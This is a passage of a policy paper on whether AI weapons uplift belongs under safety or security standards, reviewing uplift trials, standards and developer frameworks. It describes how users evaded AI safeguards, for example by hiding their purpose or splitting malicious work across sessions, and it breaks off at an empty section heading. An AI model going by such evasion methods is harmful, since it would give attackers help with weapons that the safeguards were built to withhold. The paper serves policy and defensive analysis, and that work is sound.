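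Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the weak result was only partly due to written advice being no substitute for hands-on practice. They read the model group's transcripts and notebooks for one task, in which participants had to choose the right materials before starting the bench work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as choosing correctly because their orders included the right items, but the notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use the right materials with the right method. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

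Bad advice from the models caused some of the failures, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The null result is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but poor evidence about current ones. The reanalysis is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it does not measure how much.

### Trials on a computer

Uplift is much easier to find when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had attempted four of the sets without models, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, which suggests that the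 novices were not using the models' full abilities.

The participants used models with safeguards, yet 89.6% reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. The figure is a reason for concern about safeguards in 2025, although it is self-reported.

A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials that recruit only novices could miss the people a model helps most.

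### Trials of written plans

Other researchers ask participants for a plan and have experts grade it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The institute found no comparable trial at the six other developers it examined. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift and that this contributed to its decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4.

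Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial with 527 non-experts and a model that Amazon had not yet released. One group never had the model, another had it from the start, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. This design separates help in writing a plan from help in improving one. The experts who graded the plans did not know which ones involved the model.

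For both kinds of help, the researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale. Radiological plans met this threshold, but chemical, biological and nuclear plans did not. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested.

The graders also judged at least 19% of the model's instruction to be expert quality in every field, including the three without material uplift. A developer therefore cannot infer uplift from impressive answers alone. But nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are only expert guesses about what would have worked.

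The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices spent five hours planning the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used a new model, Beam, and ten used an existing model, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not significant, and the developers concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The comparison alone cannot support that conclusion, because neither group worked without a model. It can only help to show whether Beam adds to a risk that already exists.

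### What developers conclude

Developers don't wait for conclusive trials. In 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help novices.

Anthropic judged in September 2026 that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon. Only vetted customers can use Mythos 5.1 directly. In June, Anthropic had concluded that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

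These judgements go further than the Active Site result, but they concern newer models and are partly precautionary. Together with the computer-based trials, they make weapons uplift a serious design question, even though nobody has a reliable estimate of its size. How to classify the resulting harm depends on how the person got the help.

### An ordinary request

In the simplest case of weapons uplift, a customer with a valid account asks the model a question and it answers. The developer may have decided not to block the subject, because the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

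Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins. Its safety classifier let most of the work through "by design", because the company had built it to stop novices from getting help with known, potentially catastrophic weapons. Anthropic does not allege that the researchers meant harm. They were not authorised users, because they reached Claude from regions the company does not serve. But a customer in a permitted country could ask the same questions, and the classifier would be no more likely to block them.

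If that customer secretly wants a weapon, the model and the classifier have still worked as their developer designed them to. The account is valid, and nobody has altered the software or seen anyone else's data. This is hostile use of a working product, so it belongs in the same box of the intent and direction table as the robot owner's assault. It is more like milling gun parts, though, because an answer on a screen cannot injure anyone by itself.

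A security engineer could object that the customer broke Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibits weapons development. The customer resembles someone who rents time on a milling machine and makes gun parts against the owner's terms. IEC's note on inside attacks might cover both cases, but only because the supplier chose to forbid weapons. An analyst who follows ISO/SAE 21434 would still find no compromised asset.

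Sometimes the model answers a plain request that the developer intended to block, because the classifier missed it. The customer has not tricked the system, so the developer has a performance problem to fix rather than a security breach. The closest comparison among existing standards is ISO 21448, which covers failures such as a working camera not recognising a pedestrian in low sun.

### A request that gets past the safeguards

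Other customers know that the developer would refuse to help them, so they try to prevent the refusal. They may disguise their purpose or use a jailbreak, which is wording that defeats the model's training to refuse.

Anthropic found a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so no single session showed the full plan. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

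The group's misuse of the model looks a lot like an attack under IEC's main definition, because the group deliberately evaded the safeguards and violated the developer's policy. Even a user with a valid account doesn't have permission to get answers the safeguards are meant to withhold.

It is harder to say what the user has compromised. The software is unchanged, and other customers' data is safe. The best candidate is the restriction itself. IEC's definition of compromise includes the unauthorised disclosure or use of information, which could cover an answer that the developer meant to withhold. However, a stolen file exists before the theft, whereas the model may compose the answer only when somebody asks for it. Safeguard bypass therefore resembles an attack but does not exactly match the usual kind.

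The line between a bypass and an ordinary request is also blurred. An Iranian user working on spyware, rather than weapons, made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine of them. The safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small web-development jobs, each harmless by itself. An AI developer would willingly answer any one of those requests from an honest customer. They amount to a bypass only because of the plan that connects them, which the developer can see only by looking across many sessions.

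Some users avoid a safeguard without defeating it. Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for risky virus research that came through a platform serving dozens of scientists. In response, the platform's developer sent another company's more permissive model the prompts that Claude would refuse. A security assessment of Claude alone would not count this as a failure because Claude's safeguard had worked, even though the scientists could still get an answer elsewhere.

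### Copies of the weights

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Someone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Stealing a model's weights from the developer's servers is a familiar security problem because the thief takes them without authorization and compromises their confidentiality. The theft doesn't require any malfunction in the model. Anthropic lists the security of its weights among its protections against chemical and biological weapons, alongside classifiers and access controls.

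The theft of a capable AI model could lead to injury, because the safeguards around the original do not come with the copy. This link between theft and injury is unusual. ISO rated the theft of know-how as not relevant to machine safety, and the draft of EN 50742 required no protection for confidential data.

Some developers publish their model's weights for anyone to download. There is then no secret to steal, and nobody is unauthorised, except perhaps under a licence that the developer can hardly enforce. A downloader who seeks a weapon is like someone who buys a milling machine outright. Retraining the model to stop refusing is tampering, but with the downloader's own copy, so there is no other owner for a security standard to protect. Misuse of an openly released model is therefore hostile use of a working product, and the supplier has less control over it than over an ordinary request.

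The table compares the routes, with open release separate from theft.

| Route | Did anything malfunction? | Was anyone unauthorised? | What was compromised? | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers an ordinary request | No, unless a safeguard missed a request it should have blocked | No, although the purpose may break the terms of use | Nothing | Hostile use of a working product |
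| A request gets past the safeguards | The safeguard failed, while the rest of the system worked | The user may have a valid account but not permission for that answer | The restriction on what the model provides | Similar to an attack on a product |
| Someone steals the weights | Not in the model, though the developer's defences failed | Yes, the thief | The confidentiality of the weights | An ordinary security matter |
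| The developer releases the weights openly | No | No, apart from any breach of the licence | Nothing | Hostile use of a working product |

### Is the request "readily predictable"?

Security standards help least when the model simply answers, so it matters whether safety standards could cover that case. Most of ISO/IEC Guide 51's wording fits it. The guide covers harm to anyone the product affects, including the victim of an attack, and making a weapon is a use the supplier did not intend. The remaining question is whether that use "can result from readily predictable human behaviour".

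Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a billion users and that one in ten million of them wants help with a weapon. The expected number of such users is 1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 100. If the users' intentions are independent of one another, the chance that there are none is e<sup>-100</sup>, which is less than one in 10<sup>43</sup>, so the developer can be practically certain that some exist.

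The developer can accurately predict how many users will seek a weapon but can hardly predict whether any particular user will. Suppose it builds a detector that catches 99 of the 100 weapon seekers and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. The detector would flag about a million innocent people, so about one flagged user in 10,000 would be seeking a weapon.

The guide's wording fits a population of users better than an individual user. Drafters have to consider uses that are predictable from the "collective experience of the end user population", without needing to know which child will climb a chest of drawers. A lack of past attacks would not be decisive either, because ISO/IEC warn in a note that the absence of an incident history "does not necessarily imply a low risk".

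This reading makes foreseeability depend on sales. With 10,000 users and the same rate, the expected number of users seeking weapons is 0.001, so a supplier could fairly call such a user unforeseeable. Misuse of the same model would then become foreseeable only after the model became popular. That is odd, but it follows from the argument that a company selling a million knives can predict knife attacks.

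Predicting that the users exist does not show how much harm the model adds. Suppose each of the hundred has a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding with public tools, and the model doubles that chance. The expected number of successful attacks then rises from 0.1 to 0.2. A safety assessment would need to know the increase in each user's chance of success and the severity of an attack. Researchers use uplift trials to try to measure the increase, but the trials so far have covered only parts of the work, mostly with novices.

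### What the drafters probably meant

The case against this reading is that Guide 51 was not written with predictions about a whole population in mind, since its examples are about mistakes and shortcuts. A designer can look at a chest of drawers and see why a child would climb it, but the hundred weapon-seekers are predictable only because a billion people will include a few of almost every kind. If that kind of prediction counts, murder is a foreseeable misuse of kitchen knives, cars and matches, and the phrase "foreseeable misuse" excludes little.

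The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC take this narrower view in *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), which limits reasonably foreseeable misuse to "lawful and readily predictable human behavior". The user may depart from the instructions on purpose but must be acting in good faith. Knowingly unlawful use is "abuse", which standards committees and manufacturers generally don't need to consider. On this view, the safety assessment does not cover people who ask a model for help with a weapon, however many of them there are.

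The guidance is good evidence of how committee members understand the term, but it is not binding. It was offered as possible input to a future revision of Guide 51, and it adds the word "lawful", which is not in the guide's definition. The population argument therefore fits the text of Guide 51, while the counter-argument fits what its drafters probably meant. A committee could adopt the population argument without breaking any rule, but it should not present it as the established reading.

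The guidance makes an exception for fields such as security, where standards do deal with abuse. That exception helps with stolen weights and, to a large extent, with bypassed safeguards. It helps much less when the model answers an ordinary request, because no asset has been compromised.

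## To which family do current AI standards assign weapons uplift?

Most AI safety and security standards leave out weapons uplift. The safety standards cover AI that runs or protects equipment, or the misuse of AI in sensitive tasks such as recruitment. The security standards cover protecting a model from attackers, but mostly don't cover harm that someone could do to others with the model's help. The fullest guidance on uplift, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), belongs to neither family and is still a draft almost two years after its release.

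### AI inside a safety function

The main document on functional safety and AI is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers three situations. The first is "use of AI inside a safety related function", as when a camera with image recognition stops a factory robot if it detects a person inside the fence. The second is a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment, such as an ordinary gate switch on a robot that plans its own movements. In the third, engineers use AI to design a safety function.

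The ISO/IEC report does address malice, in a clause on "resilience to adversarial and intentional malicious inputs" with a subclause on attacks against AI models. For instance, a saboteur might print a pattern on a jacket so that a robot's camera overlooks the person wearing it. As in IEC 61508, the concern is that an attacker could disable something that protects people.

The report doesn't apply to a chatbot that explains how to grow a virus, because the chatbot is not part of any safety function and doesn't control equipment that needs one.

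ISO/IEC is developing the report into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, which keeps the same three situations. The first part will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to the project entry in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. A proposal listed by BSI, the British standards body, adds general considerations on "how security threats can affect safety of an AI system". These are useful for the robot's camera but do not address weapons uplift. The series was still unfinished on 11 April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed voting on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples.

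### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 borrows much more from product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI outright. Its next strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components of products such as machinery, as well as systems for listed purposes such as recruitment. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must then address those risks in much the same order as in ISO/IEC Guide 51, beginning with safe design.

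The act's definition of foreseeable misuse is also close to Guide 51's. The act covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", where Guide 51 has "readily predictable human behaviour". The act's wording is slightly circular, because it defines foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. It also adds other systems as a cause of misuse, so a provider has to consider that another company's AI agent may send its product unexpected instructions.

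CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard, prEN 18228, to support Article 9. The draft they sent out for comment in May, *AI Risk Management* (2026), builds on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management". It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and covers "risks to health, safety and fundamental rights associated with an AI system". The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable.

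Two notes in the draft extend the act's definition of misuse. Foreseeable behaviour includes that of "all types of relevant users", and the misuse "can be intentional or unintentional". The second note resembles the one in ISO 14971, the medical device standard, and likewise doesn't specify whether to count users who want to cause harm. Intentional misuse doesn't always involve that aim. A recruiter who uses an applicant-screening tool to choose which staff to dismiss misuses it intentionally, but may not want to harm anyone.

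CEN and CENELEC's 2021 guidance on use conditions limited foreseeable misuse to lawful behaviour, but the definition in the AI draft does not include the word "lawful". A provider can therefore cite the definition to include people seeking weapons, or the older guidance to exclude them. The AI committee could have settled the question that Guide 51 left open, but its definition and notes don't do so.

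The draft's definition of a serious incident could also matter to victims of an attack. Following the act, CEN-CENELEC define it as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or another listed harm. Weapons uplift would lead to deaths indirectly, through what the user does later. But the definition helps to classify incidents after harm has happened, and does not specify which kinds of user a provider should consider beforehand.

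Article 9 covers only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose chatbot is not usually one of them. The act separately requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, test the models adversarially, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The draft on risk management was still some way from complete in late 2026. The committee had finalised an earlier text in December 2025 and submitted it to the European Commission with a revised scope, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The German public consultation on the May draft, listed in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran until 11 November 2026.

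### Security standards that protect the model

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Its examples of such attempts include poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

The definition of cybersecurity in the corresponding draft standard, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), refers to "malicious third parties exploiting the system's vulnerabilities". A customer who asks an ordinary question about toxins and gets an answer has not exploited a vulnerability, even if they plan to misuse the answer.

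A jailbreak fits better, because the draft covers direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI system crafted instructions to "influence its behaviour contrary to its intended use". Somebody who disguises a request so that a model ignores its training to refuse does more or less that. The definition of the attack refers only to "an attacker", which can include a paying customer even if a customer is not a third party. It would achieve little if it excluded anyone with an account.

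The draft may not cover the harm an attack causes, even when it covers the attack itself. CEN-CENELEC define the risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident affecting an AI system, and a note mentions threats that "cause harm to an organization". If a jailbroken model gave someone instructions for making a nerve agent, an analyst who looked only for damage to the system might rate the incident as less serious than an hour-long outage.

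The draft's introduction offers a way to correct the rating. It acknowledges that attacks on AI can harm people's health and safety, and it treats the security work as an input to the provider's overall risk management. The security team could report that a jailbreak is possible, and the risk management team could estimate how many people might die. This resembles the cooperation between safety and security teams that IEC recommends for factories, except that the victims here may be far from the product.

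The same draft only partly covers the theft of a model's weights. It includes confidentiality attacks that use a system's outputs or interfaces, such as sending a model many queries to reconstruct it. But CEN-CENELEC leave conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so breaking into a server and copying the weights is mainly a matter for ordinary IT security.

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18282* went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in its catalogue entry. The entry gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

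ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) sets out 13 principles covering design through disposal. Its stated aim is to "help protect AI systems". European countries had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

Three of ETSI's provisions come near weapons uplift:

- Developers must protect model weights in proportion to the risk if the weights could be confidential. This helps against theft, but not when a developer publishes the weights.
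- Developers must manage security risks from functions that a system doesn't need. A company that builds an assistant for booking flights might use this as a reason to choose a model with little knowledge of virology. ETSI's own example is a model that can handle several kinds of media in a system that uses only one.
- Developers and operators *should* tell users which uses they prohibit. This is a recommendation rather than a requirement, and telling people not to make weapons is unlikely to deter those who want one.

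ETSI also recommends checking that a model's outputs do not give users "unintended influence over the system", but it has no equivalent check for dangerous influence over anything outside the system. A developer could apparently comply with every binding provision and still sell a model that answers any question about weapons.

The newest of these documents is ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October. Its scope is "security threats and compromises specific to artificial intelligence (AI) systems", and it gives organisations guidance on detecting and limiting attacks such as data poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. In its commentary *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), the information security company IsecT observes that the standard covers threats that concern the AI system's owner, as opposed to threats to third parties, such as hackers who use AI to learn new techniques.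 Someone who uses AI to learn how to make a weapon is a threat of the second kind.

These standards may still protect the public indirectly. Preventing theft of the weights stops thieves from removing the safeguards, and preventing jailbreaks makes the safeguards harder to avoid. But a security team can only defend restrictions that someone has chosen to impose, and none of the three standards calls for withholding help with weapons.

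### Management standards

ISO/IEC also has two general AI standards from 2023 that companies can use for almost any risk. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks and builds on ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management.

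ISO/IEC 42001 can cover weapons uplift through its impact assessment, which requires the organisation to consider what a system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. This is broader than a typical security assessment because it starts with the people affected instead of the system. However, the organisation decides how serious a consequence is and what to do about it. A developer that blocks questions about dangerous viruses could comply, and so could one that allows them and records its reasons.

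ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so the guidance in ISO/IEC 23894 depends on the organisation's objectives. A developer whose objectives include public safety will treat uplift as a risk in its own right, while one with purely commercial objectives might think mainly about lawsuits. By contrast, CEN-CENELEC state that the European draft on AI risk management is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

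### NIST's guidelines on deliberate misuse

NIST is the only one of these standards bodies to make deliberate misuse its main subject. Its *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, gives voluntary guidelines for developers of large models that could pose a serious risk to the public. It defines misuse risk as the risk that a model "will be deliberately misused to cause harm", and a footnote excludes accidents. The document's first example is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

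Suppose a company is planning a new model, and a person with little training wants to use it to make a known virus. The seven objectives in the guidelines would apply as follows.

1. Identify the potential misuse. Before training, the company studies similar models already in use and predicts what its own will be able to do. It then writes a "threat profile" that describes the would-be attacker, the tasks the attack requires, how far the model could help with each, and the resulting harm. It estimates the likelihood and impact of that harm.
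2. Plan how to manage it. The company decides which safeguards each dangerous ability would require, and what it will do if they turn out to be inadequate.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary. If the virus maker could get much more help from a stolen copy, the company secures the weights against outsiders and its own staff. NIST recommends halting development if the company relies on keeping the model confidential and cannot adequately manage the risk of theft.
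4. Measure the risk. Testers try to get the model's best performance on related but harmless tasks. A "red team" plays the attacker and tries to get past the safeguards. Its task should be at least as easy as the real one, so that a failed attempt is reassuring.
5. Reduce the risk before release. The company might remove dangerous data from training, teach the model to refuse, add classifiers or admit only vetted customers. It then assesses the remaining risk, and changes or delays the release if that risk is too high.
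6. Monitor and respond. The company looks for signs of misuse, prepares for incidents, and rewards outside researchers who report weaknesses.
7. Disclose what it does. The company publishes its methods and results, except for details that would help an attacker, and shares reports of misuse with other developers.

NIST tells developers to assess only the risk that a model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. It also warns that a model may help with only some of the tasks in an attack. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a novice without the model has a 50% chance of finding a workable method, then a 10% chance of completing the laboratory work, then a 20% chance of releasing the virus successfully. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. If the model raises the first chance to 90% and the second to 15%, the overall chance rises to 2.7%, so the model adds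 1.7 percentage points.

If DNA companies then screened their orders more strictly, and this halved the chance of completing the laboratory work to 7.5%, the overall chance would fall to 1.35%, most of the way back to where it started, without any change to the model. NIST therefore recommends that developers work with scientists on measures such as DNA screening, and acknowledges that existing controls on physical materials may matter much more than the model does.

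The guidelines also help with a classification that the security standards leave unclear. In a footnote, NIST distinguish unauthorised *access*, which generally means breaking into a system, from unauthorised *use*, which means misusing access obtained legitimately. Jailbreaking a model and violating its terms of service both count as unauthorised use. So if the terms forbid making weapons, a customer who tricks the model into helping with a weapon and one who simply asks for help are both engaged in unauthorised use. The glossary blurs this distinction slightly, because it defines unauthorised access to include bypassing security measures to use a model's capabilities.

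NIST's method draws on both safety and security standards. The formula for risk, the idea of residual risk and the recommended "margin of safety" would be familiar to a safety engineer, while threat profiles and red teams come from security. The scope clause also groups risks to security, the economy and public health under the term "public safety".

The recommendation that developers consider attackers' motivations, their willingness to cause harm and how many there may be is hard to follow. Ladkin argued that engineers cannot estimate such things, and CENELEC told machine designers to ignore motive for the same reason. An AI developer with very many users can more reasonably estimate how many have bad intentions, but NIST concede that methods for assessing misuse are still immature. They also describe current safeguards as often brittle, since a model trained to refuse may comply when somebody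 rewords the request.

The guidelines are weakest on models whose weights anyone can download. NIST suggests offering such a model through a controlled service first, because the developer can do little to withdraw it once the weights are widely available. This is sensible advice about timing, but most of the sixth objective becomes much harder to meet after the weights are released.

NIST accepted comments on the second draft of its misuse risk guidelines until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. There was no sign of a final version by late 2026, and a March 2026 update to Werner's (2024) article, *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, still described the document as a draft. The draft relied partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked the same month the draft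 came out.

### How developers divide the work

Three leading developers distinguish between use and access in nearly the same way as NIST. Each has a public framework for severe risks that includes both limits on what customers can do and protection for the weights.

Anthropic applied two stricter standards under its Responsible Scaling Policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The deployment standard was meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the security standard was meant to make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic has since revised the policy, which still combines safeguards on use with security for the weights.

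The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes a similar division. Its deployment mitigations counter the misuse of dangerous capabilities, and its security mitigations guard against theft of the weights. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also separates safeguards against malicious users from security controls. It has a third group of safeguards for a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, which can happen without a human attacker.

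The "deployment" and "security" halves of current AI standards both assume that somebody means harm, although a safety engineer might expect the deployment half to deal with accidents. Someone who asks a model for help with a virus is as hostile as someone who steals its weights, and may be the same person. The developers divide the work by how the attacker gets the model's help. The safeguards team has to respond to attackers who use the company's service, while the security team has to prevent them from taking a copy of the model.

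This arrangement covers the case that other standards tend to miss, in which a customer with a valid account asks a plain question and the model works normally. It is also practical, because the two jobs require different skills. A network security specialist may know little about which questions would help someone grow a dangerous virus. Each team still depends on the other, because an attacker needs only one of the two routes.

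The frameworks are company policies rather than standards, so a developer can rewrite its own. They are also of little use once a developer publishes a model's weights.

### What governments call it

Official bodies use both "safety" and "security" for work on weapons uplift. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Weapons uplift comes under malicious use, and all three categories come under "safety". Engineers in functional safety use the word much more narrowly, mostly for malfunctions.

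Britain used "safety" in the same broad sense when it set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute to emphasise risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute had already been testing whether models could help people make weapons, so the new name moved the same risk from "safety" to "security".

In June 2025 the US government renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". The institute had produced the second draft of AI 800-1 before the change. The centre still works on security. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would submit models for it to test, with a particular focus on national security, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer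 release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The announcement later disappeared from the department's website, reportedly because of sensitivities in the White House.

These names reflect political priorities and loose use of the words "safety" and "security", so they are poor evidence of which engineering methods suit the problem.

The table shows how each document treats somebody who uses an AI model to help make a weapon.

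| Document and status in late 2026 | Relevant wording | Assignment of weapons uplift |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, published; TS 22440 series, in development | "use of AI inside a safety related function" | Neither family; the documents cover only AI connected with safety functions |
| EU AI Act, Article 9, in law; prEN 18228, draft | Misuse from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" | Possibly safety, but only for high-risk systems and only if foreseeable misuse includes malice |
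| EU AI Act, Article 15, in law; prEN 18282, draft | Attempts by "unauthorized third parties" to alter a system's use or outputs | Security for jailbreaks; ordinary requests left out |
| ETSI EN 304 223, published | "help protect AI systems" | Security for theft of weights; ordinary requests left out |
| ISO/IEC 27090, published | "security threats and compromises specific to" AI systems | Security for model theft and prompt injection; ordinary requests left out |
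| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894, published | Consequences of foreseeable misuse for people and societies (42001) | Neither family; the organisation decides |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Models "deliberately misused to cause harm" | A separate category, misuse risk, that uses methods from both families |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI frameworks, company policy | Safeguards on use, and security for weights | Divided by how the attacker gets the model's help |

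## Which standards family should govern weapons uplift?

Most standards bodies have left weapons uplift out of their AI documents, while NIST and the leading developers treat it as a separate subject. A committee that took it on could treat it as a safety problem, a security problem, a joint task for both families, or a separate problem that needs its own rules. Researchers have defended the first three options. The fourth has no obvious defender, so the version below combines arguments from several writers who each support part of it.

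### How far "safety" has stretched

Part of the disagreement is about what "safety" means. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word has undergone "concept creep" in AI, a term from psychology for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. For example, "bullying" once meant repeated aggression among children and now includes adults shunning a colleague at work.

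They start from safety engineers' definition of "safety", which covers only harm to people's health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has come to cover new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder harms, such as a chatbot making its users anxious.

Fearnley and Habli don't judge whether this is progress, but they see two benefits. Developers look at a wider range of risks and how those risks interact, and they have to state which harms a safety argument covers. The drawbacks include disputes between factions and a field with too much to do. Fearnley and Habli quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine America's workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and help laid-off workers. Another drawback is "safetywashing", or presenting a general improvement in a model's abilities as an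 improvement in safety.

They mention malicious use only in passing, when they list what the British government and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, count as AI safety. They don't ask whether including malicious use there is itself a form of creep.

The complaint about overload applies only partly to weapons uplift, and less than it does to injustice or anxiety. Death from a virus is the kind of harm that safety engineers have always tried to prevent. The cause is new, because the harm depends on another person's decision to commit a crime.

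Most AI researchers would accept weapons uplift as a safety issue. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a broad conception of AI safety, which includes misuse, with a narrower one focused on catastrophes. Help with a weapon that could kill thousands fits both. But a standards committee also needs suitable methods to take on a subject, whereas a research field can adopt one just by working on it.

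### The case for safety

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming the people, environment or assets around it. The definition includes harm from a system that does exactly what its makers specified. A model that answers a question as intended can therefore be unsafe if the answer helps somebody make a weapon.

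Khlaaf considers security threat modelling a poor way to measure such harm, because it is meant to protect the system from its surroundings. A safety assessment can still include a threat model, since a threat can count as one kind of hazard.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) shows what a safety assessment of weapons uplift might look like. It treats a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a hazardous event in the sense of ISO/IEC Guide 51, and builds a safety case around it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965.

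In the example, the developer first considers removing the hazard, but the training data is too large to remove every relevant fact. The developer then uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about its safety rules before answering. Finally, whoever is responsible for the risk decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Under a British principle, they should keep reducing it until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

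Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for writing safety cases mainly to justify a release, after the important design choices have been made. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the test flights didn't crash. This is a strong argument for the safety approach, because a developer chooses the training data long before customers use the model, and later safeguards have to make up for that choice.

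The approach deals less well with deliberate attackers. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that jailbreaks remain possible after training. They treat this as a residual risk, like the small chance of a spill at a nuclear plant, even though people who write jailbreaks study the defences and try again.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) deals with this better. It argues that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a set threshold, and it assumes that the developer can notice a growing risk and respond within a month. The month is an arbitrary placeholder, but including a reaction time is useful because it makes the argument depend on what the developer does when somebody gets past the safeguards.

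A safety assessment also needs defined operating conditions, and Khlaaf points out that a general-purpose model has none. Aviation authorities certify a particular type of aircraft against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) similarly argues that engineers can design safety into a whole system but never into a model alone. A committee could instead assess the service that customers use, including its filters and account checks, but it would then have little to assess when a developer publishes only the weights.

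The other difficulty is deciding how much risk is tolerable. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the routine risks of living. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that such limits should come from democratic deliberation, and that AI developers have taken over the decision because governments have not agreed on any limits. A safety standard for weapons uplift would need somebody to say what increase in the chance of an attack is acceptable, and politicians are unlikely to volunteer to do that.

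### The case for security

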